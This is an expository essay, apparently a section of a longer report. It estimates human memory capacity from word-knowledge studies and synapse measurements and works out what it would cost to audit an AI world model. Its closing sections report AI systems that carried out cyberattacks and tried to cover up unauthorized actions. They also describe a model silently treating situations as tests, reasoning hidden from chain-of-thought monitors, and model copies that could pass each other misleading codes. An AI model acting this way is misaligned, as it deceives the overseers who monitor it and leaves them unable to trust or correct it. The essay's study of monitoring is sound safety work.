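Mollica and Piantadosi ran an experiment for only one of the five rows, word frequency. They asked 251 people online to judge which of two words was more common, and each person made 190 such comparisons. The words came from 20 frequency bands, and they left out the rarest and most common words. People chose correctly 76.6% of the time.

To convert this to bits, Mollica and Piantadosi assumed that people sort words into *M* frequency levels and make a mistake whenever the two words being compared are in the same level, which happens with probability 1/*M*. An error rate of 23.4% gives about four levels, or two bits per word, which makes 80,000 bits for 40,000 words.

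This leaves out lucky guesses, which halve the error rate to 1/(2*M*). Including them gives about two levels, or 1.1 bits per word, and a total of about 44,000 bits.

Some separate evidence supports four levels. People had trouble distinguishing words within about five neighbouring bands, and 20 bands divided by five is four. But with four levels and lucky guesses, people should have scored 87.5%, so something else must have caused some of the errors, possibly the database of word counts that the researchers used for the correct answers. Its counts may not match how often a particular person has come across each word. Mollica and Piantadosi acknowledge this and consider their estimate conservative. Even a complete ranking of all 40,000 words would take only 554,000 bits.

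### What the total leaves out

Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate leaves out intonation, how sentences connect in conversation, how people use context to work out what a speaker means, and what particular speakers and accents sound like. It also leaves out knowledge of which words are likely to follow others. That knowledge is hard to count because it overlaps. Someone who knows that "Mary walks" is a likely phrase probably doesn't need to learn separately that "John walks" is too.

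A larger omission is knowledge of the world beyond the meanings of words. The total includes what "zither" means, for example, but not where people play zithers. It also excludes knowledge of faces, personal events and skills.

By a rough calculation, a million facts could add as much as 41 million bits, or about 5 megabytes, to the 1.5-megabyte estimate for language. This assumes that each fact links two of 50,000 concepts through one of 1,000 relations, such as "is in" or "is made of". Each fact then takes at most about 41 bits to specify. Some of these facts would already be counted in the language estimate as part of what the words mean.

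These omissions help explain why the published total is only about an eightieth of a billion bits, or a fortieth after the correction. At Landauer's rate of two bits per second, a child would need 16 minutes to learn 1,900 bits a day, or about half an hour to learn 3,700.

But subtracting one total from the other wouldn't show how much people know apart from language, because part of the gap could come from the difference in method. Landauer's rate includes things people later forget, and may count relearned knowledge more than once. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate only what an adult ends up knowing about the language, and count it once.

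## Storage limits worked out from synapses

Von Neumann's estimate of about 10²⁰ bits for human memory is far larger than most later ones. He assumed that each of ten billion nerve cells takes in 14 distinct signals a second, counted each signal as one bit, and multiplied by a life of about 60 years, or two billion seconds:

14 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁹ = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits.

This total measures memory only if the brain keeps every signal for life, which von Neumann assumed. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, so each would have to hold 2.8 million bits to store the total. Measurements of real synapses suggest that each holds fewer than five bits.

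### Why synapses might store learning

A nerve cell sends signals along a fibre called an axon and receives them on branches called dendrites. Many synapses lie where an axon meets a small bulb called a spine on a dendrite. An impulse arriving there can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and make the receiving cell more likely to fire. The strength of the synapse is the size of this effect.

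A synapse's strength changes with experience. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* explains that when the cells on both sides are active together, the synapse gets stronger and the spine grows. This affects how the receiving cell responds in future, as storing a memory requires. If someone hears the word "zither" while looking at one, stronger synapses between the active cells could later help the word bring back the sight.

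### Twenty-six sizes

A synapse can store more information if the brain can set its strength more precisely. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured this precision in the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming new memories. They used the volume of the spine's head as a measure of strength, because the two are closely related. They reconstructed a block of tissue 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre from electron-microscope images of thin slices. The block contained 449 synapses and 287 spines that lay completely inside it.

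Occasionally, one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same impulses and belong to the same receiving cell, so learning should push them to the same size. Any remaining difference shows how imprecise the process is.

The researchers found 17 usable pairs, ten in the block and seven in tissue from two other rats. They calculated each pair's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the two volumes divided by their average. The median was 0.083, and small spines matched as closely as large ones. Spines that shared an axon but were on different dendrites had a median of 0.39 and were no more alike than random pairs, so a shared axon isn't enough to make two synapses match.

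The largest spine head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues spaced their sizes so that a synapse meant to have one size would be closest to that size 69% of the time. This makes each size about 17% larger than the one below it, so the number of sizes that fit in the range is

log 60 / log 1.169 ≈ 26.

Picking one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits. With a stricter threshold, they got 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

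The figure of 4.7 bits assumes that the sizes can always be told apart. But at the 69% threshold, a synapse would be mistaken for a neighbouring size 31% of the time. That leaves about 1.2 bits of uncertainty, so measuring a synapse's size would reveal only about 3.5 bits about its intended size. However, measurement errors may have made the pairs look less alike than they were, so Bartol and colleagues regard 26 sizes as a minimum.

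Seventeen pairs is a small sample, but the researchers calculate that 17 random pairs would match this well only about once in 5,000 tries. They left out a group of three synapses on one swollen axon ending, where the middle spine was larger than the other two, but say that including it would make little difference.

### Twenty-four sizes from the same tissue

Several of the same researchers later reanalysed the block with a different method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). They sorted 288 spine heads from smallest to largest. They grouped the smallest with every spine close enough in size that it could have been its pair, then started a new group with the next spine, and so on. They based the cutoff on the median coefficient of variation of the block's ten pairs, which they put at 0.12, so the largest spine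 in a group could be about 19% bigger than the smallest. This produced 24 groups.

The earlier method counts evenly spaced sizes across the whole range, including any that no synapse has, while the newer method counts only sizes that occur in the sample. The spines in the block covered a 163-fold range, enough for about 30 groups of this width, so some sizes were missing.

Samavat and colleagues also show that their method is less sensitive to unusual spines. Adding one very large spine from an older study raises their count from 24 to 25, while the earlier method's count rises from 26 to 39. The comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier count of 26 covered only the range of the paired spines, and the same formula applied to the full 163-fold range already gives about 33. A count of 39 sizes is still only 5.3 bits.

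If all 24 sizes were equally common, a synapse would hold log₂ 24, or 4.59 bits. But some sizes are more common than others, with 36 of the 288 spines in the most common group. This makes a synapse's size easier to guess and lowers the estimate to 4.1 bits, with a standard error of about 0.4. Samavat and colleagues treat 4.1 and 4.59 bits as lower and upper bounds.

The two measures of precision, 0.083 and 0.12, may differ only because of how the researchers calculated the standard deviation. Samavat and colleagues divided by *N* − 1. For a pair, this gives a result √2 times as large as dividing by *N*, and 0.083 × √2 is about 0.117. Bartol and colleagues don't say which version they used. With 0.117 in their formula, the number of sizes would fall to 19, or 4.3 bits.

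### From one synapse to a whole brain

Multiplying 10¹⁴ synapses by 4.7 bits gives 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes. Merkle reports estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and the table shows how much the total varies across this range.

| Synapses | 1 bit each | 4.1 bits each | 4.7 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1.3 terabytes | 5.1 terabytes | 5.9 terabytes |
| 10¹⁴ | 13 terabytes | 51 terabytes | 59 terabytes |
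| 10¹⁵ | 125 terabytes | 513 terabytes | 588 terabytes |

AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* gives a narrower range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses. At 4.7 bits each, these synapses could hold 106 to 188 terabytes. AI Impacts prefers an estimate of 10 to 100 terabytes, but bases it on what most computational neuroscientists reportedly believe rather than on a separate measurement.

All these totals assume that synapses throughout the human brain resemble a few hundred synapses from one part of a rat's brain. Bartol and colleagues cite a study of mouse cortex that also found similar sizes in paired spines, which gives the assumption some support. But Samavat and colleagues say that the number of distinguishable strengths differs between parts of the brain and changes with a synapse's history. Bartol told Scientific American that a precise measurement for the whole brain was "still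 a long way off".

### Where the petabyte came from

Popular accounts often put the brain's capacity at a petabyte (1,000 terabytes), 17 times the result above. The number appears in *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* (2016), the Salk Institute's press release about the 2015 study. In it, Terrence Sejnowski, a senior author of the study, said the new measurements raised conservative estimates tenfold, to "at least a petabyte". The release includes no calculation, and the study gives no figure for the whole brain.

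At 4.7 bits per synapse, a petabyte would require 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses, more than the highest count in the table. Scientific American reported a capacity of one petabyte and about 100 trillion connections, which implies 80 bits per connection. Sejnowski may have reached the petabyte figure by taking 100 terabytes, the top of the range that AI Impacts describes as the common view, and multiplying by ten.

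A synapse with three possible sizes, the number neuroscientists had previously distinguished, holds 1.6 bits, and one with 26 holds 4.7. The capacity is only three times as large, although there are nearly ten times as many sizes, because bits increase with the logarithm of the number of sizes. Multiplying the capacity by ten would therefore also be a mistake. A later press release, Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024), repeats the tenfold claim. It also attributes the 4.1 to 4.6 bits to each of the 24 strength categories, when that is the amount each synapse holds.

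In 2010 the psychologist Paul Reber had already given an even larger figure, telling a reader in *What Is the Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?* that the capacity was around 2.5 petabytes. He started from a billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and argued that capacity grows exponentially because each neuron helps with many memories, but he didn't show how this leads to 2.5 petabytes. Each of his trillion connections would have to hold 20,000 bits. Sharing neurons between memories can increase the number of memories, but not the total information the parts can hold. Reber also acknowledged that nobody knows how to measure the size of a memory.

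### Why people know less than synapses could hold

Landauer estimated that people remember a little over a billion bits, or about one bit for every 100,000 synapses. For several reasons, we should expect a large gap between this estimate and the storage limit worked out from synapses.

Multiplying 4.7 bits by the number of synapses assumes that every synapse is independent. But some synapses are near-copies of each other, which is the only reason Bartol and colleagues could measure precision. Two synapses that always end up the same size together hold about 4.7 bits, not 9.4. According to the Salk Institute, such pairs make up perhaps a tenth of the connections in the hippocampus, so exact duplication explains only a small part of the gap. Synapses with partly similar histories would also hold some of the same information, though nobody has measured how much.

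A synapse's size also reflects activity that taught the person nothing, and it varies partly by chance, since even two synapses with the same history differ slightly. Spines also come and go. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* cites turnover in rodents of up to 15% a day in sensory cortex and 5% in motor cortex. If every spine were equally likely to disappear, a loss of 5% a day would leave about a fifth of the original spines after a month. Lasting memories must therefore depend on unusually stable spines, or on groups of synapses that can lose some members. It isn't clear how much of the turnover is random and how much reflects learning.

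Much of what synapses store is not concepts or facts. Reber told Scientific American that the brain's information includes how to speak and move, and how to feel and express emotions. People also need synapses to see and hear. The 59-terabyte total covers all of this, and nobody knows what share holds factual knowledge.

Even the synapses that do store facts probably don't hold one fact each. Fan and Mysore (2024), in *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing patterns*, studied this in a Hopfield network, a simple mathematical model of memory. Each pattern the network stores is a list of numbers, one for each unit. To store a pattern, the network multiplies the numbers for every two units and adds the result to the connection between them. The strength of the connection between units *i* and *j* is therefore

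*w*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *x*ᵢᵏ *x*ⱼᵏ,

where *k* runs over the stored patterns. If three patterns add 2, 5 and 1 to a connection, only the total of 8 remains. The connection holds some information about all three patterns, but nobody could recover any of them from it alone.

In the model, the information that connections held about any one pattern fell roughly in proportion to the number of patterns stored. A group of connections also held more information about a pattern than its members did separately. Similarly, looking at one coin doesn't show whether it matches another, but looking at both does. The effect doesn't raise the limit on storage, just as comparing two coins doesn't let them hold more than two bits. Fan and Mysore found the effect in groups of up to 19 connections and expect it to level off in much larger ones.

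Fan and Mysore's model also helps explain why people may be unable to retrieve everything their synapses hold. Information about a pattern passes first to the connections and then to whatever the network later retrieves, and each step can lose some of that information but can't add any. Fan and Mysore estimate that the number of patterns held in the connections grows as *d*^1.2, where *d* is the number of units, while earlier work found that the number the network can retrieve grows in proportion to *d*. The exponent is uncertain because they extrapolated it from small groups of connections, and a real brain is much more complicated than a Hopfield network.

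Synapses are also unreliable, which makes their exact strength hard to read. Bartol and colleagues calculated that if an impulse has a 10% chance of releasing any neurotransmitter, it would take 1,306 impulses to average out the randomness to within 8.3%. At one impulse a second, that is about 22 minutes. People can recognize a picture in a few seconds, so the brain presumably combines rough signals from many synapses instead of reading each one precisely.

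For these reasons, 59 terabytes is a poor estimate of what anyone knows. It also isn't a strict upper limit on what a brain could hold, because it includes only the information in the sizes of synapses. Samavat and colleagues note that chemical and structural changes could store more, and the pattern of which cells connect to which could too.

### What the spare hardware might be for

Landauer suggested that human memory may be so flexible because the brain has more hardware than it needs for what it stores. People can recall a song from a few notes or a neighbour from a description, and a store that used every bit efficiently might be much worse at this.

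Hopfield networks show how such a trade could work. In the standard version, where each unit has two possible values, a network of *d* units can retrieve about 0.14*d* patterns. A network of 1,000 units can therefore retrieve about 140 patterns of 1,000 bits each, or 140,000 bits in total. Its 499,500 connections, each with 141 possible strengths, have room for about 3.6 million bits, roughly 25 times as much. In return, the network can often restore a whole pattern from a damaged or incomplete version without searching through a list.

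A factor of 25 is still tiny compared with the gap between Landauer's billion bits and the 470 trillion bits (59 terabytes) that synapses might hold. People may learn too slowly to use more of the space. To fill it in 70 years, someone would have to store about 320,000 bits in every waking second, compared with Landauer's rate of two.

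## The size of the audit

Going through a world model of human breadth once could take about two person-years or about 33 million person-years, depending on the estimate of its size. The table shows five rough calculations, which count a person-year as 2,000 hours of work and use assumed rather than measured paces.

| What the auditor goes through | Amount | Assumed pace | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
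| Concepts | 50,000 | 5 minutes each | 2 |
| Facts | 1 million | 1 minute each | 8 |
| Everything learned in a lifetime | 1 billion bits | 2 bits a second | 70 |
| Pairs among 30,000 concepts | 450 million | 1 minute each | 3,750 |
| Everything synapses could hold | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits | 2 bits a second | 33 million |

Ten people could finish the first two jobs in about a year. But a minute per fact may be too fast, since it is enough to check "pails have handles" but not a claim about the safe dose of a drug. Cyc's staff took about 11 minutes to write each statement, and checking one should be quicker. Even at ten minutes each, a million facts would take 83 person-years, which a large company could afford.

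Auditing a lifetime's learning would take 70 person-years if the auditor absorbed everything in the model at the rate Landauer measured for people studying. Checking only the facts would take less time because they are a small part of Landauer's total. If a fact takes 41 bits to specify, a million facts make up only about 4% of his billion bits. The rest would have to cover things such as faces, scenes and personal events, which an auditor may have less reason to check.

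The estimate of 33 million person-years is based on hardware capacity, not knowledge. An artificial network's file size also reflects its capacity. If a network has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each is stored in 16 bits, its file takes up 432 billion bits. Reading the file at two bits a second would take 30,000 person-years, but it would take just as long before training, when the network knew nothing.

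### Pairs of concepts

Auditors might want to look at pairs of concepts because two harmless pieces of knowledge can be dangerous together. Someone can know what bleach and ammonia are without knowing that mixing them gives off a toxic gas. A list of the person's concepts would include both chemicals but wouldn't show whether the person knew the mixture was toxic.

A set of *n* concepts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of concepts roughly quadruples the work. With 60,000 concepts instead of 30,000, checking every pair would take 15,000 person-years. Even 30,000 concepts form about 4.5 trillion groups of three, which would take 37 million person-years to check at a minute each.

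An auditor could skip most of this work if the model listed its connections. Reading a million stored facts would take eight person-years, and the auditor could ignore every pair of concepts with nothing stored about it.

That would show what the model has stored, but not what it could work out. A model with no stored fact about mixing bleach and ammonia might still predict the result from general chemistry. People's tacit beliefs pose the same problem, and a more readable file wouldn't solve it.

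### What a random sample can rule out

Checking a random sample takes much less time. If a share *p* of the facts are bad, the chance that *n* random checks find none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about *e*^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. An auditor who finds nothing wrong in *n* checks can therefore be 95% confident that the share of bad facts is below about 3/*n*.

| Facts checked, out of a million | Time at 1 minute each | Bad facts that could remain | Chance of finding a single bad fact |
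|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 50 hours | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 500 hours | 100 | 3% |
| 300,000 | 5,000 hours | 10 | 30% |

If an auditor worked for three months and found no faults, the model could still contain about a hundred bad facts in the million. That is an excellent result if the bad facts are wrong birthdays. But if the only bad fact is a working recipe for a weapon, the sample has a 97% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would need to check 950,000 of the million facts.

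The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every bad fact. An auditor who notices only half of them would have to double the upper limit, from 100 to 200. Random sampling also requires a list to sample from, which was the weak point in Hartmann's vocabulary study. An auditor who can't list a model's facts can only sample questions to ask it, and the result depends on who wrote the questions.

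Targeted checks can do better when the auditor knows where to look. If all the dangerous facts are among 10,000 about poisons and diseases, one person could read all 10,000 in about a month. An automatic checker could also screen the whole list first. If it judged both good and bad facts correctly 99% of the time, and 100 of the million facts were bad, it would flag 99 of the bad ones and about 10,000 good ones, which a person could review in another month. This is far better than sampling, but it requires a readable list and an accurate checker.

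### Whether a network's units match human concepts

Large language models, AI systems that learn by predicting text, are neural networks and don't keep their knowledge in a list. A neural network is built from many simple units called neurons, each of which combines its inputs into a single number. The counts of human concepts and facts would transfer easily to such a network if each neuron stood for one concept, but early research suggested that neurons don't work this way. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

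Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe the first network's activity using a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one thing, but they choose the length of the list themselves. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used lists of about 16,000 and 131,000 features for the same language model. *FADE* (2025) suggests that longer lists may divide concepts more finely among the features. The number of features is therefore a poor measure of how many concepts a model has. A count of English words has a similar problem, because it depends on whether "nomad" and "nomadic" are separate entries.

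Counting neurons has a similar problem, because a bigger network can have more units for the same part of the world. Cammarata trained versions of one image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

Cammarata now thinks neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. He counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, and estimates that in one recent language model roughly 90% of these outputs have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This progression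 makes sense, but no single dictionary entry would cover everything the neuron responds to.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output, as well as what activates them. One neuron helps produce the word "John" for two unrelated topics, the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

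Researchers found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers could still read the fact from the group, but not from any one neuron. An auditor therefore can't count a model's facts by counting its neurons, or expect to remove a fact by switching off a single neuron.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token (a word or part of a word) if its prediction error may rise by only 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. At a minute per neuron, an auditor would need 2.4 person-years to review the neurons the largest model uses for one token.

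As the models got larger, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. These numbers imply that the largest model has about 1.3 million neurons. Labelling each neuron once, at five minutes per neuron, would take about 55 person-years. That is manageable, and the labels would work for every token, but someone would still have to work out what the neurons do together.

A model may also have concepts that no person has, so the number of human concepts is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the model. An auditor could search the network for each of the 42,000 words a typical 20-year-old recognizes, but that list would omit any concept with no human equivalent. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that searches that start from a chosen concept can't cover everything, because they depend on people's ideas of what to look for.

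### What labelling costs

Heiko Paulheim estimated in *How Much Is a Triple?* (2018) that a statement in a hand-built knowledge base costs about $2 to $6 to produce, with Cyc near the top of the range. Automatic methods, which mostly extract statements from existing text, cost about 1 to 15 cents per statement. At these rates, a million statements would cost about $2 million to $6 million by hand, or $10,000 to $150,000 by automatic methods.

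These prices are for writing knowledge down in a readable form. An auditor of a neural network instead starts with knowledge the network already stores, and has to work out what each unit means. Paulo and colleagues automated this for features. They recorded when each feature became active over 10 million tokens of text, then showed a language model 40 short passages in which the feature was active and asked it to describe what the passages had in common. They estimated that writing the labels would cost $200 per million features.

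That price doesn't include checking the labels. Another language model scores each label by using it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that the same method cost about $50 for 540 features, with $5 spent on writing the labels and $45 on scoring them.

| Work | Cost per item | Cost per million |
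|---|---|---|
| Producing a statement by hand (2018) | $2 to $6 | $2 million to $6 million |
| Producing a statement automatically (2018) | 1 to 15 cents | $10,000 to $150,000 |
| Writing a feature's label (2024) | 0.02 cents | $200 |
| Writing a feature's label (2025) | 0.9 cents | $9,300 |
| Writing and scoring a feature's label (2025) | 9.3 cents | $93,000 |

The two prices for writing a label differ by a factor of about 46, probably in part because the researchers paid different rates for their language models. The 2025 figure also comes from a small job. In that study, checking a label cost nine times as much as writing it, so a budget for writing alone would be far too small. At the 2025 prices, writing and checking labels for 50,000 features would cost about $4,600. Paying a person $50 an hour to spend five minutes on each feature would cost about $208,000.

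Newer methods could further reduce the work of labelling. Meng and colleagues trained a language model to describe a feature from its direction in the network's internal space, without reading any example passages. Training used up to 48,000 labelled features, but each new label then took only one short prompt. The labels from their main version agreed with existing ones for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set. Agreement was as low as 20% for features in the late layers of the same network.

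The tests used only features whose existing labels had passed a quality check, so agreement could be lower for the rest. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because the existing labels came from passages that activated the feature and could be wrong. If a million features were relabeled and half the new labels disagreed with the old ones, someone would have to settle 500,000 disagreements.

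Results for neurons have been better. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is easy to rule out, as were the unrelated pictures in Standing's memory tests. The description "about American states" might pass this test for a neuron that responds only to Colorado.

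Tigges and colleagues also tried a harder test. They switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its output with what a model predicted from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable. The descriptions captured much of what the neurons did but left out some of what the model used.

### Labels that look right

A label made with little effort can also be wrong without looking wrong. *SAGE* (2025) notes that methods that write a label in a single pass often don't test it, and miss features that respond to several different patterns. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the passages that activated a feature most strongly were often too narrow, while labels based on passages from the full range of activation strengths could be too vague to be useful.

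Some features give the labeller little or no text to read. In the longer list that Paulo and colleagues studied, an average of 15% of features were never active in their 10 million tokens. This fell to 1% when they used text closer to what the features had been trained on, so many of the features had been inactive only because of the choice of text. An auditor who doesn't know what text to try could mistake a rare feature for an unused one. By the 3/*n* rule, a feature that is inactive for 10 million random tokens could still be active up to 300,000 times in a trillion.

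Other features are hard to label because they relate more to the model's upcoming output than to its input. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the input. They suggest changing such a feature's activity and labelling it by the effect on the output.

An auditor also needs to know how good the labels would look if there were nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches.

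Méloux and colleagues report that several methods for interpreting networks, including sparse autoencoders, can give plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing about the world. An auditor could run the same labelling method on an untrained copy of the network and see whether the trained one does clearly better. This would add work to the audit, but without some such comparison, a million sensible-looking labels would be weak evidence that anyone understood the model.

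### Steven Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, thinks understanding a large world model would be a huge research project at best. He imagines one with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections, each recording how strongly one node implies another. One connection might mean that cars with a certain brand of tyre often have a certain style of hubcap, but a person inspecting it would see only two node numbers and a strength.

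At five minutes per node and a minute per connection, labelling this model would take about 8,750 person-years, or $875 million at $50 an hour. A large company could pay for that once, but Byrnes argues that the bigger difficulty is that the model would keep changing. He expects a system that thinks at human speed to consult its world model about five times a second and edit it about as often.

Five edits a second is 432,000 a day. If each took a minute to review, the developers would need about 1,300 full-time reviewers for every copy of the system. They could pause the system while the reviewers caught up, but Byrnes expects that a competitor who didn't pause would then overtake them. Automatic labelling would help, and labelling a day's edits would cost about $40,000 at the 2025 price for writing and scoring a label. Many edits would probably be too small to need a new label.

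Byrnes also doubts that clever reorganization could make the model simple, because the world it describes is complicated. He points out that people easily recognize tens of thousands of visual categories, and probably hundreds of thousands. The dictionary-based counts support only a few thousand, but that would still be enough for his argument, since nobody could describe them all in a few hundred lines of code.

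He accepts that a more readable model is better, other things being equal, but he thinks the advantage is minor. In his view, a billion unlabelled parameters are as hopeless to read as a trillion. He compares the choice to one between asteroids 100 and 150 kilometres wide, either of which would kill everyone.

The most careful argument that a world model can be audited doesn't require anyone to read the whole model. A brain-like world model could be smaller than today's largest language models and organized more like human thought, so human labels would fit it better. Its designers could also keep it separate from the policy, the part of the system that chooses actions. Auditors could then use the world model to predict what would happen if the policy were in charge, and discard the policy if the predictions included, say, many deaths.

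This would greatly reduce the labelling, because the auditors would need to recognize only the outcomes they cared about. If a thousand nodes were enough to identify serious harm, labelling them would take about 83 hours. The prediction could still use the other nodes, even though they had no labels.

Byrnes replies that a plan in such a system might be a list of several thousand unlabelled nodes, and he asks what procedure would show whether the plan would kill anyone. The auditors would have to find every node that represents a serious harm, including any that the system invented. The world model would also have to predict the plan's consequences correctly. If it wrongly predicted that a chemical would be harmless, a dangerous plan could pass the audit, however well the auditors had labelled its nodes.

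Recent work by Tigges and colleagues weakens one part of Byrnes's argument. Their agents wrote useful descriptions of neurons without being told what the neurons meant, so a structure without labels need not stay unreadable. The results don't address the rest of the argument, because describing a neuron is much easier than working out what a plan involving thousands of neurons will do, and because the model they studied was finished, not editing itself several times a second.

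### Why Anthropic's team changed its aim

The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, used to work mainly towards a complete explanation of a network, dividing it into understandable parts and describing how they interact to produce its behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, and the team has more urgent uses for its tools.

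One of these uses is monitoring. Safety teams can read the reasoning a model writes out while solving a problem, but this helps less if the model does more of its reasoning internally. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

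Another use is investigating incidents. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Finding out what was happening inside the model at the time is a much smaller job than a full audit, because investigators need to understand only what affected one decision.

For such work, researchers can translate a model's activity at a particular moment into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model. The first writes a description of the activity, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

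When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to confirm their findings with other methods, because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Two copies of a model could in principle learn to communicate in a code that misleads a human reader.

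Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses tools of this kind to monitor models in use, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Reading a model's activity also has the same limits as any other sampling. If monitors correctly found nothing wrong in 30,000 random moments, up to one moment in 10,000 could still be bad, or 100,000 in a billion. Monitors can check far more than 30,000 moments, but they can't find knowledge that the model hasn't yet used.

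Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would directly help make AI safe. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal, partly on the grounds that understanding a network's mechanisms makes it much easier to tell what is really going on inside it, and cites progress in finding simpler circuits (groups of connected units that carry out a task).

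Neither team's decision shows that a complete explanation is impossible. Lindsey's reasons are partly about urgency and would apply even if a full audit were certain to succeed in ten years. The evidence that most neurons have one main function is also very new. Cammarata published his essay in October 2026, and the studies by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap followed in November, weeks before Lindsey's update.
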